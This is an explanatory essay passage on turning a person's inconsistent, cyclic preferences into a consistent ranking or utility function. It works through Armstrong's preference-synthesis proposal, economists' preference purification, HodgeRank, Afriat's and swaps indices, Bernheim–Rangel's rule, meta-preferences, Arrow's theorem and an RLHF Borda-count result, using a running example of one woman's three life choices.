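Mara's concept of caring for her father could split into separate parts in the same way. In her current picture, he is safe, she is with him, and she does the work herself. If she paid for a carer and worked part-time, only the first would be fully true. We can't tell from her preference for F over J which of the three matters most to her.

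Some concepts are much harder to break down. One reader of Armstrong's proposal said that he valued positive conscious experience but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. Armstrong replied that the web of connotations should deal with this, though he agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do it. His reply seems too quick, because an unfamiliar system may lack the usual signs of consciousness, such as a face or a voice.

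His later work on concept extrapolation addresses the general problem. In the AXRP interview, he uses "model splintering" to describe what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down and need extending. A concept can have one plausible successor or several. For example, "It's hot today" once referred to both a physical quantity and a feeling. Physicists developed the first into the modern definition of temperature, but the feeling is also a plausible successor to the original concept.

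One of Armstrong's examples is an AI system that learns to produce happy pictures from images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Once it can change the writing, it can produce a miserable face with "happy" written on it, and nothing in the original pictures determines whether this counts as a happy picture. Armstrong wants the system to detect that the two features no longer occur together and to generate several candidate interpretations of its goal. In experiments with simpler images, his team found that the new, unlabelled pictures a system receives can show which features no longer occur together, and therefore which candidates are worth considering.

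Somebody still has to choose between the candidates. Armstrong mentions several ways to do this, including asking people and consulting their meta-preferences, and says that nobody knows yet which will work best. He takes encouragement from history. The men who declared that "all men are created equal" did not mean to give women the vote, but he thinks one can trace a fairly straight line from their words to the suffragettes, though that line is easiest to see for people who already approve of women's suffrage.

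### The rational self inside

Many economists have dealt with inconsistent preferences by assuming that people have consistent ones underneath. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students choosing between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug, and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, so it is hard to see why the two figures should differ so much, but the difference doesn't show which one is wrong.

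Economists usually respond by treating the inconsistency as the result of a mistake and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. He defines a preference as a person's ranking of two options after she has thought about everything she considers relevant, so his preferences are total, unlike Armstrong's partial ones. Inertia, overconfidence and addiction are among the flaws he lists that can distort such a ranking. He thinks the ranking is useful evidence of what is good for the person once an economist has removed the distortions, although getting what she prefers isn't the same as doing well.

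Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They know that economists don't believe this literally, but argue that purification works only if people have a hidden capacity to form consistent preferences, and that psychology provides no evidence of one. If shoppers buy whatever is on prominent display, psychologists can explain this by what catches shoppers' attention. Calling one pattern of attention correct and the others mistaken adds nothing to the explanation.

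Even perfect reasoning might not produce the consistent preferences that purification needs. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and unlimited information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if these facts don't determine which is better overall, and he feels drawn to whichever is at the front, he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. He could adopt a fixed preference to be consistent, but there would be little reason to attribute that preference to Joe.

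Hausman replied that some cases are clear. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) answers that Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror and not hungry, but in the cafeteria he would equally regret having too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self doesn't help if his answer also depends on where he is when asked.

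This argument is convincing in the cake and mug cases, but it doesn't apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that a household paying more than it needs to for the same electricity has probably made an error, because the options can be ranked by price regardless of how anyone feels. *Preferences a better-informed self would have* can rely on similar cases, such as Ahmed and his train.

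*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later paper, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. ("Econ" is a nickname for the perfectly rational person of economic theory.) It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It bases purification on structural rationality, which avoids the implausible psychology of an inner agent. But structural rationality is a weak requirement, because Mara could satisfy it by giving up any one of her three answers.

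Armstrong doesn't need to assume an inner rational agent either. He would record one partial preference from Joe in the cafeteria and another from Joe at the mirror, without calling either a mistake. Infante and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which they call *regularisation*, to economists who want to keep their usual models. For example, a model of unemployment may require everyone to have one home address, although some people have two and others have none. The economist assigns each of them one address so that she can use the model, without claiming to have discovered where they really live.

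### Nothing left to check against

If Mara's utility function is a regularisation, it isn't clear what would make it accurate. In response to Armstrong's proposal, Charlie Steiner argued that a human being is physically a collection of atoms, and has preferences only under some simplified model of her. Once someone has chosen the model and the procedure for extracting preferences from it, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Steiner found this deeply counterintuitive but also liberating, because the task is then to model people as they want to be modelled.

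Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he talks of constructing the utility function rather than learning it. In the AXRP interview, he also denies that human value has a "true essence" to be found. Moral realists, who believe that there are facts about what is valuable, may think he is giving up too early. He answers that none of their theories includes a working method for finding those facts.

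Armstrong was less consistent when Steiner worried about how to explain this to the public. He suggested saying that people have no actual *consistent* preferences, and that the aim is a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties. But an approximation has to approximate something, and the best candidate is the collection of partial preferences Mara starts with. These exist before anyone constructs a utility function for her, even if counting them as her preferences was a choice.

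Mara's reaction to her utility function provides at least a rough check on it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong says that a result can be wrong from the point of view of the person whose preferences it started from, if it strongly contradicts what she would want. He doesn't give her a veto, because some of her preferences will rest on false beliefs and others will have to change to become consistent. He also expects almost anyone told "this is what you really prefer" to answer "no", simply because someone else is telling them. If Mara rejects her utility function, it may be a bad one, or she may just dislike being told what she prefers.

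## Fitting one ranking to contradictory comparisons

The simplest form of synthesis looks for the consistent ranking closest to a person's comparisons. It leaves out meta-preferences and takes every answer at face value. Someone still has to define "closest", and for Mara two reasonable definitions give different rankings.

### Least squares

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, developed a method, now usually known as HodgeRank, for ranking things like films and online sellers from huge numbers of incomplete and conflicting ratings. It works just as well on one person's answers. Let yᵢⱼ be the number of points by which she prefers option i to option j. The method gives each option a score s, choosing the scores that make the sum of

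(sᵢ − sⱼ − yᵢⱼ)²

over all her comparisons as small as possible. The gaps between the scores then come as near as they can to the gaps she stated, with one large miss counting for more than several small ones.

If she has compared every pair, each option's best score is its average margin, counting its comparison with itself as 0. Caring for her father (F) wins one comparison by 6 and loses one by 1, so its score is (6 − 1 + 0)/3 = 5/3. Studying abroad (S) gets (1 − 2 + 0)/3 = −1/3, and keeping her job (J) gets (2 − 6 + 0)/3 = −4/3. The ranking is therefore F, S, J.

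| Mara's answer | Points | Gap between the scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| F over J | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| J over S | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| S over F | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Sum of squares | 41 | 14 | 27 |

The remainders are equal because an equal split minimises the total squared error. The gaps between any three scores add up to 0 round the cycle, but Mara's points add up to 9, so the scores have to miss her answers by 9 points in total. Putting the whole miss on one answer would give a squared error of 9² = 81, while sharing it equally gives 3² + 3² + 3² = 27. The method therefore takes 3 points off every answer, which halves her 6-point preference and reverses the other two.

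The remainder is a pure cycle, in which each plan beats the next by 3 points and none is better overall. The sums of squares for the ranking and the cycle add up exactly to the total (14 + 27 = 41), so about a third of the total fits the ranking and two-thirds is cyclic. Jiang and colleagues think that a ranking should always come with this kind of information about its reliability, because a large cyclic remainder means that the data may not support any reasonable ranking. By that standard, Mara's ranking deserves little trust, since most of the total is cyclic.

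With more options, it also matters where the cycles are. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The ranking between the groups is sound even though the rankings within them are unreliable. Mara's three plans might likewise all be clearly better than a dozen plans she never mentioned.

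### Overturning as little as possible

Least squares reverses two of Mara's answers, although reversing one would be enough to remove the cycle. A different rule is to choose the ranking that overturns the least total strength of judgement. There are only six possible rankings, so we can check them all:

| Ranking | Answers overturned | Points overturned |
|---|---|---|
| F, J, S | S over F | 1 |
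| S, F, J | J over S | 2 |
| F, S, J | J over S, S over F | 3 |
| J, S, F | F over J | 6 |
| J, F, S | F over J, S over F | 7 |
| S, J, F | F over J, J over S | 8 |

The winning ranking is F, J, S. It requires dropping only her weakest answer, which leaves the earlier scores of 8, 2 and 0.

*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by niplav, takes a related approach. It represents preferences as arrows between options and looks for the smallest change that makes them consistent. Counting the changes would not be enough for Mara, because reversing any one of her three arrows removes the cycle, so the choice of which arrow to reverse has to depend on how strong each preference is.

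The least-overturned rule is easy to apply to three plans but much harder with a long list. Twenty options have more than two quintillion possible rankings, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. With least squares, computing time grows only as about the cube of the number of options, which is a large part of the method's appeal to Jiang and colleagues.

### Which plan comes second

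Both rules put caring for Mara's father first. They differ on whether keeping her job or studying abroad comes second, even though she compared those two directly and preferred her job by 2 points.

Least squares puts studying abroad (S) second, ahead of her job (J), because of how each compares with caring for her father (F). She prefers S to F by 1 and F to J by 6, which together imply that she prefers S to J by 7. But when she compared S and J directly, she preferred J by 2, which counts as −2. The method gives the direct answer a weight of two-thirds and the indirect one a weight of one-third, so S ends up ahead by 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 7 = 1. Her job would have come second only if she had preferred it to studying abroad by more than 3.5 in the direct comparison.

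These weights make sense if each answer is a measurement of some true gap, with errors of about the same size. The indirect route relies on two measurements, so it is less accurate than the direct one but still worth using. The weights are harder to defend if Mara's answers are judgements that she stands by. Suppose her sister takes over the care of their father, so that F is no longer available. The least-squares scores then favour studying abroad, although Mara said that she would rather keep her job. The only evidence for that ranking is how she compared each plan with F. Fitting the scores again without F would put her job first.

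The least-overturned rule has the same weakness in how it ranks F and S. It puts F above S only because of what she said about J, so if she lost her job, its ranking would still put caring for her father first, even though she said she would rather study abroad.

Both rules produce consistent rankings, so we can't use consistency to choose between them. The choice depends on whether it is worse to misstate the size of several preferences or to reverse the direction of one, which is a value judgement about how to treat Mara. Other definitions of "closest" don't avoid this judgement. Jiang and colleagues also discuss minimising the sum of the misses without squaring them, which gives extreme answers less influence. For Mara, the smallest possible sum is 9 under each of the six rankings, so all six tie. If we ignore her points and count only the direction of each answer, least squares gives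 all three plans a score of 0. niplav (2023) compares two methods of resolving inconsistent preferences on seven criteria, and finds that two of the criteria are incompatible.

So the points do all the work in both rankings, although they may be the least trustworthy part of what Mara said.

### Measuring inconsistency in money

Economists usually observe what people buy, but not how strongly they prefer it. In the early 1970s, the economist Sydney Afriat proposed an index that uses money to measure how serious a contradiction is.

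Suppose someone has 100 units to spend on points in two accounts, and a coin toss will decide which account pays out. In one round, a point in account A costs 1 unit and a point in account B costs 2. She buys 20 points in A and 40 in B. In the next round the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 in A and 20 in B. In each round, the combination she bought in the other round would have cost only 80 units, leaving 20 for more points, so no utility function that increases with points can explain both choices.

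To calculate Afriat's index, we shrink all her budgets by the same proportion until no such contradictions remain. Here the budgets have to shrink to 80 units, so her index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

Mara has no budgets, but we can do something similar with her points by ignoring every preference up to a certain size. Ignoring preferences of 1 point or less removes the cycle and leaves the ranking F, J, S. The least-overturned rule gives the same ranking because both methods break the cycle at its weakest preference. Their results can differ when there are several cycles, since Afriat's index depends only on the largest adjustment that any cycle needs, regardless of how many cycles there are.

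In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues measured the index in 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, at prices that varied at random. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of its two accounts, and the person received €0.25 for every point in that account.

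The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though each person made 50 choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, people on low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than those on high incomes. Less educated people scored 2.6 points lower than more educated people, women 2.4 points lower than men, and older people 5.1 points lower than younger people.

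People whose consistency index was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and family circumstances. The association stayed about the same when Choi and colleagues added further controls, which suggests that the index captures something about how people make decisions outside the experiment. It doesn't show that becoming more consistent would make anyone richer.

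A high score doesn't mean the choices were good, either. Someone who put every point into account A in all 25 rounds would score a perfect 1, even though A was often the more expensive account and no more likely to pay out. Choi and colleagues checked for this by adding a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts and prices swapped, since swapping two equally likely accounts shouldn't matter to anyone. The average score then fell to 0.733. Many people's choices therefore came closer to maximising some utility function than to maximising a sensible one.

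Choi and colleagues describe the shortfall as earnings that people "waste". Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that this reading is questionable and shows that a person with less stable preferences can score higher than someone with more stable ones. It is therefore risky to use the index to rank people by how rational they are, but safer to use it to check whether someone's choices contradict each other at all.

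### Counting the better options passed over

Afriat's index measures inconsistency but doesn't identify a ranking. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) set out to do both. For each possible ranking, they go through a person's choices and count how many available options the ranking places above the one she chose. Those options would have to swap places with her choice for the ranking to explain it. The swaps index is the smallest average number of swaps that any ranking needs, and the ranking that achieves it is their best estimate of her preferences.

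For Mara's three answers, the basic version produces a tie. The rankings F, J, S; J, S, F; and S, F, J each need one swap, because the index doesn't use her points. Apesteguia and Ballester also describe a version that gives each swap its own weight. If the weights are Mara's points, this version is the least-overturned rule. The basic version is the only index, apart from changes of scale, that meets seven conditions they set out. One condition is that relabelling the options makes no difference, and the index no longer meets it once each pair has its own weight.

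They applied the basic swaps index to an experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 each chose from 11 menus of two goods. Seventy of them were perfectly consistent. Among the other 58, the correlation between the swaps index and Afriat's was only 0.51, although both are meant to measure distance from rationality. One participant looked fairly consistent on Afriat's index, because the largest adjustment needed was small, but made three mistakes and passed over six better options in total.

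The best argument for the swaps index is a theorem showing that it can recover a person's true ranking even if she sometimes fails to follow it. It does so if, for every pair of options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse one when both are available. Several standard models of error satisfy this condition, including ones in which people misjudge values at random or occasionally slip when making a choice. The condition can fail if she tends to overlook good options, since she may then rarely choose them.

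Mara's answers can't satisfy the condition, whatever her true ranking is, because she answered each question only once and under any ranking she chose the worse plan at least once. The theorem would begin to be useful if she answered the question about F and S twenty times and chose F fifteen times.

### Ranking only what never conflicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid estimating a hidden ranking. They place x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, they leave the pair unranked.

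Mara's cycle is almost exactly one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples. On her three answers alone, the rule reproduces the cycle. They avoid this by requiring a choice from every possible set of options, including all three plans together. If Mara chooses F from all three, she has chosen F once when S was available and S once when F was available, so the rule leaves F and S unranked. F is still above J and J above S, but this doesn't put F above S, because the rule's rankings don't have to be transitive. They do have to be free of cycles, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that they always are once every set is included.

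Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks whichever plan Mara picks from all three as the best. They see this as a strength, since the rule never implies that a person should have chosen something else. They also prove that any other rule with this property leaves at least as many pairs unranked. But the rule is nearly useless to Mara, because she would have to choose a plan before she could use the rule to find out which was best. It is more useful to someone who has to act on her behalf and already knows what she would choose.

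The rule can also be too cautious, or not cautious enough, because it ignores how often a person makes each choice. One of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, put into everyday terms, is somebody who makes 100 choices between lunches:

| Available | Chosen | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta | Soup | 48 |
| Pasta, salad | Pasta | 48 |
| Soup, salad | Salad | 2 |
| Soup, pasta, salad | Pasta | 2 |

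The ranking with the fewest swaps is soup, pasta, salad, which needs four, while any other ranking needs at least 48. Bernheim and Rangel's rule puts salad above soup, because the person never chose soup on the four occasions when both were available. It also leaves soup and pasta unranked, despite 48 choices of soup over pasta, because the person twice chose pasta from all three. If the person has a stable ranking and makes occasional mistakes, the swaps index is much more likely to be right. But if salad and soup appeal to the person in some special way when they are the only options, the 96 choices about other pairs are poor evidence of how the person ranks these two.

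### Noise, context or conflict

Each method gives up something different. Least squares discards the cyclic remainder, and the least-overturned rule discards whole judgements. Afriat's index does not count contradictions below a certain size. Bernheim and Rangel keep all the choices but give up a complete ranking. How much these losses matter depends on what caused the inconsistency. Choi and colleagues list possible causes in their experiment, including slips, simple rules of thumb, framing effects, and an unobserved factor that changed between choices.

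If Mara's 1-point preference for studying abroad was a slip, discarding it loses nothing. Asking her again would be a good test, because slips shouldn't consistently favour the same option.

Context is harder to deal with, because Mara may give the same answer every time she is asked the same way. Bernheim and Rangel use the term *ancillary condition* for a feature of the situation that can affect a choice but shouldn't affect how we evaluate the result, such as the order of the options or which one is the default. To separate these features from the options themselves, they suggest checking whether the feature would still mean the same thing if someone else made the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, but keeping a job may seem grasping to Mara only because she would be the one turning down her father. If so, the grasping and decent versions of J count as one option under this test,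 and the cycle that separating them had removed comes back.

When a person's choices vary with an ancillary condition, Bernheim and Rangel let economists exclude some of them, such as choices made while confused or manipulated. They want economists to state their reasons openly, because the choices alone often give no reason to exclude one rather than another. For example, someone may prefer one option a day in advance and the other when the moment comes. An economist could trust the earlier choice because temptation didn't affect it, or the later one because only then did the person fully appreciate the reward.

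Finally, the cycle may come from a conflict between things that Mara cares about, as it would if she had only her father's needs in mind in the first conversation, money in the second and her remaining years for studying in the third. The method of Jiang and colleagues can treat such criteria as if they were separate voters, but her answers tell us only one gap on each criterion and nothing about the others. Here are three ways of filling in the rest, each of which would have led her to give exactly the same answers:

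| What Mara didn't mention | F | J | S | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 2 | 1 | F, J, S |
| Caring for her father would leave time to study, but her job wouldn't | 10 | 2 | 5 | F, S, J |
| Caring for her father would leave her with almost no income | −4 | 2 | 1 | J, S, F |

Each total is the sum of her points on all three criteria. In the second row, her years for studying are worth 5 points under S, 4 under F and none under J. In the third row, the loss of income takes 10 points off F.

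The least-overturned rule happens to match the first row, and least squares the second. The two rules agree only on which plan comes first, and in the third row they are wrong about that too. No method of fitting a ranking to her three answers could distinguish these cases, but asking her how caring for her father would affect her income could.

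## Armstrong's method for combining preferences and meta-preferences

Suppose somebody now asks Mara about her reasons one at a time. She says three things matter to her: her duty to her father, financial security and her own growth. She scores each plan from 0 to 1 on each of these reasons, and gives each reason a weight.

| Reason | Weight | Caring for her father (F) | Keeping her job (J) | Studying abroad (S) |
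|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Security | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Growth | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The total for F is (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.64, so caring for her father ranks first, although each reason favours a different plan. A weighted sum like this is central to synthesis as Armstrong described it in 2019. The rest of the method turns Mara's scattered thoughts into a table of this kind, then adjusts the numbers according to her wishes about her own preferences.

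### From scattered thoughts to a weighted sum

Mara might picture her father eating alone, or falling on the stairs, or her sister's anger if she left, and each picture contains a partial preference. Armstrong starts by sorting similar partial preferences into groups, which for Mara are duty, security and growth. He expects machine learning to do this, mainly by using how closely people associate the concepts in them. Meta-preferences could also guide the grouping. If someone strongly wishes to be free of bias, the method could use her idea of what a bias is to put her biases in a separate group.

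The next step extends each group to all possible situations. Without it, a utility function could agree with everything Mara has thought and still give no guidance about anything new. The extension uses only the narrow criterion behind the group. In Armstrong's example, a fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft in every possible world, which would rank all worlds on that point alone. The situations include the past and the person's own state, because people have preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead. Armstrong later said he wasn't sure that preferences need this extension before they can be combined.

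The method then normalises the groups to a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. Armstrong expects this to produce compromises. For instance, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

Armstrong describes his method as partly the reverse of how Jacob Falkovich used a spreadsheet to look for a life partner. Falkovich split his goal into subgoals himself, then compared candidates two at a time on each subgoal to build scores. Armstrong wants similar scores, but he would have machine learning find the subgoals. Mara's table is closer to Falkovich's spreadsheet, because she named her own reasons.

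### Preferences about the world and about oneself

A sum can favour an option that is superb in one respect and dreadful in another. Armstrong thinks this is fine for some preferences. He wants to reduce both poverty and the risk of human extinction, and if all his effort ended up going to whichever cause it helped more, he wouldn't mind. If p and x measure success at the two goals, and v and w are their weights, the total is simply

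v × p + w × x.

Armstrong also wants to be generous and to read interesting books, and he would certainly complain if he ended up never reading again. He calls these identity preferences because they concern the kind of person he wants to be. Wanting to understand black holes oneself is an identity preference, while wanting some human to understand them is a preference about the world.

For identity preferences Armstrong proposes a smooth minimum, which mostly follows whichever preference is doing worst. If g is the score for generosity and r the score for reading, his formula is

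v × g × e⁻ᵍ/(e⁻ᵍ + e⁻ʳ) + w × r × e⁻ʳ/(e⁻ᵍ + e⁻ʳ).

When the two scores are far apart, the fraction attached to the lower one is close to 1 and the other fraction is close to 0. With both weights at 1, the results look like this:

| Generosity | Reading | Sum | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.07 |

The sum gives the first and last rows the same score, but the smooth minimum scores the first much higher. The last two rows show a flaw in the formula. If Armstrong is stuck at no generosity, reading more lowers his total, which can't be what he wants. Another smooth minimum, −ln(e⁻ᵍ + e⁻ʳ), always rises when either score rises, so the flaw is in the formula used here, not in the general idea.

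For Mara, the choice between the two rules decides the outcome. A plain minimum of her unweighted scores gives F 0.1, J 0.3 and S 0, so it picks J, keeping her job. The plain minimum ignores the large weight she gives to duty, but Armstrong's formula, extended to three reasons and using her weights, still puts J ahead, though only by 0.155 to 0.145. The flaw can't affect this result, because it never arises with scores between 0 and 1. So Mara's best plan may depend on whether she wants her father to be well looked after, a preference about the world, or wants to be a good daughter, a preference about herself.

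Armstrong thinks most people's preferences behave more like a minimum than a sum. If something cut everyone's life to a third of its length, or put a vicious totalitarian government in power, people would find it very bad even if they gained a lot in other ways. One reader replied that he didn't think this was true of him, and Armstrong answered that the reader might not be typical. That is fair, but it also means no single rule will suit everybody.

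Armstrong came to the same view in *Relative exchange rate between preferences* (2019), which recommends copying how a person actually trades off her preferences instead of deciding in advance to combine them with a sum or a minimum. This requires imagining her in situations far from her present one, such as a life in which she is already very generous but never reads. Copying her trade-offs is an improvement, but it relies on answers about unfamiliar situations, to which the method otherwise gives less weight.

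### Wishes about one's own preferences

Suppose Mara wants to be less ruled by guilt, and this meta-preference is strong enough to halve the weight of duty. The totals become F 0.39, J 0.455 and S 0.26, so keeping her job (J) now ranks first. A smaller reduction would also put J first, as long as the weight of duty fell below about 0.34.

Her wish doesn't mean that she wants her father to suffer. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* distinguishes "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight". The third weakens the preference for being thin without strengthening the preference for being fat. Similarly, Mara's wish can at most reduce the weight of duty to zero.

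She also wants to be more generous, which has the opposite effect if caring for her father is generous. Armstrong would first combine the two meta-preferences, in the same way as ordinary preferences, and then apply the result to the weight of duty. If they were equally strong, they would cancel out and F would stay ahead. A meta-preference doesn't take priority just because it is higher-order. Armstrong thinks a vague desire to live up to some formal standard needn't overrule a strong love for a particular person.

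Many meta-preferences also come with conditions. *Conditional meta preferences* (2019) gives the example of wanting to stop believing in a cause if acting on it leads to disaster. Mara might want to be less ruled by guilt only as long as her father is safe. The weight given to duty should then rise again if he starts having falls.

#### Why the order matters

A meta-preference can be about another meta-preference, so Armstrong requires them to be ordered so that each refers only to preferences below it. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes the resulting procedure as working from the top down, with each finished level changing how the one below it works.

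Without an order, preferences can affect their own weight. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so if it gives extra weight to simple preferences, it increases its own weight. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so it could undermine itself.

In 2018 Armstrong proposed a way to handle circles like these. The method goes through the values in every possible order, lets each one adjust only those that come later, and averages the results. Suppose Mara wants to trust her feelings and also wants to trust her principles, both with a weight of 1, and each wish cancels the other. If feelings come first, they keep their weight of 1 and principles drop to 0. The other order reverses this, so each gets an average weight of 1/2. The method always gives an answer, but Armstrong said that there was "no real insight" in the mathematics, and the 2019 version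 leaves most self-reference aside as unsolved.

#### Preferences about the method

Mara might also have views about the procedure, for instance that it should judge each plan by its weakest point. Armstrong lets such preferences alter the method, but he first combines them using the standard method, even if they conflict with it, to guarantee that the process finishes. They can change a step in the process, for example by giving simple preferences extra weight, but they cannot directly determine the result by requiring the final utility function to be simple. *Synthesising divergent preferences an example in population* (2019) applies the method to somebody with a preference for simple theories.

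Armstrong gives the standard procedure a default weight, and the method moves further from that procedure the stronger the wish is compared with this weight. Suppose we mix Mara's weighted sum with her plain minimum, giving the sum the default weight and the minimum the weight of her wish. F leads by 0.11 under the sum and trails by 0.2 under the minimum, so it stays ahead only if the default weight is more than about 1.8 times the weight of her wish. Mara has never thought about the default weight, so whoever designs the procedure has to choose it.

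### A robot with eggs and cubes

Armstrong had to replace one of his rules before he could work through his own illustration. He had planned to combine comparisons by adding them up, so that a comparison of weight 1 adds half a point to the preferred outcome and subtracts half a point from the other. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* (2019) shows that the resulting scores can conflict with a direct comparison. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C, and prefers B to C, D and E. A wins twice and scores 1. B wins three times and loses once, so it also scores 1, even though the person prefers A to B. If B also beat a sixth outcome, it would score higher than A.

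Armstrong's replacement is the least-squares rule from Jiang and colleagues, except that each squared error counts in proportion to the weight of the comparison. He thinks that when people prefer something only slightly, they also don't much mind if the ranking gets it wrong. In the example, A ends up 2/3 above B and B 2/3 above C, while D and E are each 1 below B.

For Mara's original three answers, the scores must still miss the answers by 9 points in total, but they now miss the stronger answers by less. They miss her 6-point answer by 0.9 points, the 2-point one by 2.7 and the 1-point one by 5.4. The ranking is F, S, J, as with ordinary least squares, but S leads J by 0.7 points instead of 1.

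In *Full toy model for preference learning*, a robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs in a room with a conveyor belt and four bins. It prefers putting a cube in the cube bin to putting it in the egg bin with weight 20, and it prefers the cube bin to the floor and the floor to the egg bin with weight 12 each. These weights are slightly inconsistent, because the two steps of 12 add up to 24, not 20. The least-squares rule gives 10.46 for putting a cube in the right bin and −10.46 for putting it in the wrong one. The robot's preferences about eggs are all 3 points weaker, and the corresponding figure is 8.60.

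Armstrong then adds meta-preferences. The robot wants to treat cubes and eggs alike, with weight 1, so every weight moves 1 point towards its counterpart. Applying the rule again gives about 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs, which is closer, but making them equal would have needed a meta-preference of weight 1.5. The robot also wants only the bins to matter, with weight 2, which is enough to cancel its two preferences about the conveyor belt, with weights of 2 and 1. Finally, it wants the method to give less weight to preferences it states inconsistently. Subtracting the standard deviation of its answers from each weight lowers the cube and egg figures to 9 and 8.40, and the final function lies between these and the earlier ones.

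Adding a second robot introduces identity preferences. Before work starts, the first robot doesn't care which of them does the sorting. Once they are working, it cares a great deal about not falling behind, and stops caring when it has caught up. A smooth minimum captures this well. But the robot predicted its own preferences wrongly, so the method must use either its current preferences or its future ones. If the robot has a strong meta-preference for its future preferences, the method uses those, despite the wrong prediction.

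Armstrong found one of the model's results odd. The robot thinks it is bad for an egg to move along the belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. Nothing links the two groups of outcomes, so the rule sets their averages equal. An egg at the start of the belt then has a value of 2 and an egg that has left the room a value of −2, whereas common-sense values would start at 0 and only go down. A reader of *Toy model piece #5* asked why unconnected groups should have equal averages, and Armstrong essentially answered that no information justifies anything else. In this case, by luck, the robot's own meta-preference deleted the odd values.

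The toy model shows that the steps fit together and produce a definite function, but it is much weaker evidence that they would work on a person. Armstrong couldn't find a suitable real machine-learning agent to use, so he wrote the robot's preferences himself and assumed that machine learning would discard the unimportant ones. A reader pointed out that people who answer surveys struggle, often without realising it, to use a scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more than others. The method would use such answers as weights.

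### Why rankings aren't enough

Weights would be less of a worry if the method could do without them and use only the order in which each reason puts the plans. A theorem about voting, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, rules this out. It concerns rules that turn several voters' rankings into one, and it applies equally well if the voters are Mara's reasons. One would want such a rule to meet four conditions:

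- Whatever the separate rankings are, the rule produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If every reason favours X over Y, the result puts X above Y.
- The order of X and Y in the result depends only on how each reason ranks X against Y.
- No single reason always decides.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all four.

Majority voting among Mara's reasons shows how things can go wrong. Suppose that caring for her father would bring in even less money than studying abroad, but would leave her more time to learn than her job does. Her reasons then give these rankings:

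| Reason | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | F | J | S |
| Security | J | S | F |
| Growth | S | F | J |

Two of the three reasons favour F over J, two favour J over S, and two favour S over F. Together they produce the cycle Mara started with, even though each reason is consistent on its own.

Using weighted scores avoids the cycle, because a weighted sum always produces a transitive ranking. If F now gets 0.1 for security and 0.5 for growth, and everything else stays the same, the totals are F 0.63, J 0.53 and S 0.26. The comparison between F and J depends only on the scores of those two plans. Arrow's theorem does not apply because the sum uses how strongly each reason favours a plan, which the theorem leaves out.

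The alternative is to give up one of the conditions. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives each option a point for every option ranked below it. With the rankings in Mara's original table, J gets 4 points, F gets 3 and S gets 2. But if studying abroad had been above keeping her job in the ranking by duty, J and F would tie at 3. This breaks the third condition, because the order of J and F in each ranking would be the same as before.

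People can also use the Borda count without noticing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's comparisons of possible answers. It proves that standard versions of this method implicitly use the Borda count when the comparisons depend on something the system can't observe. For Mara, that could be the reason she has in mind when she chooses. If she had each reason in mind equally often, a system trained only on her choices would put J first, while her own weights put F first.

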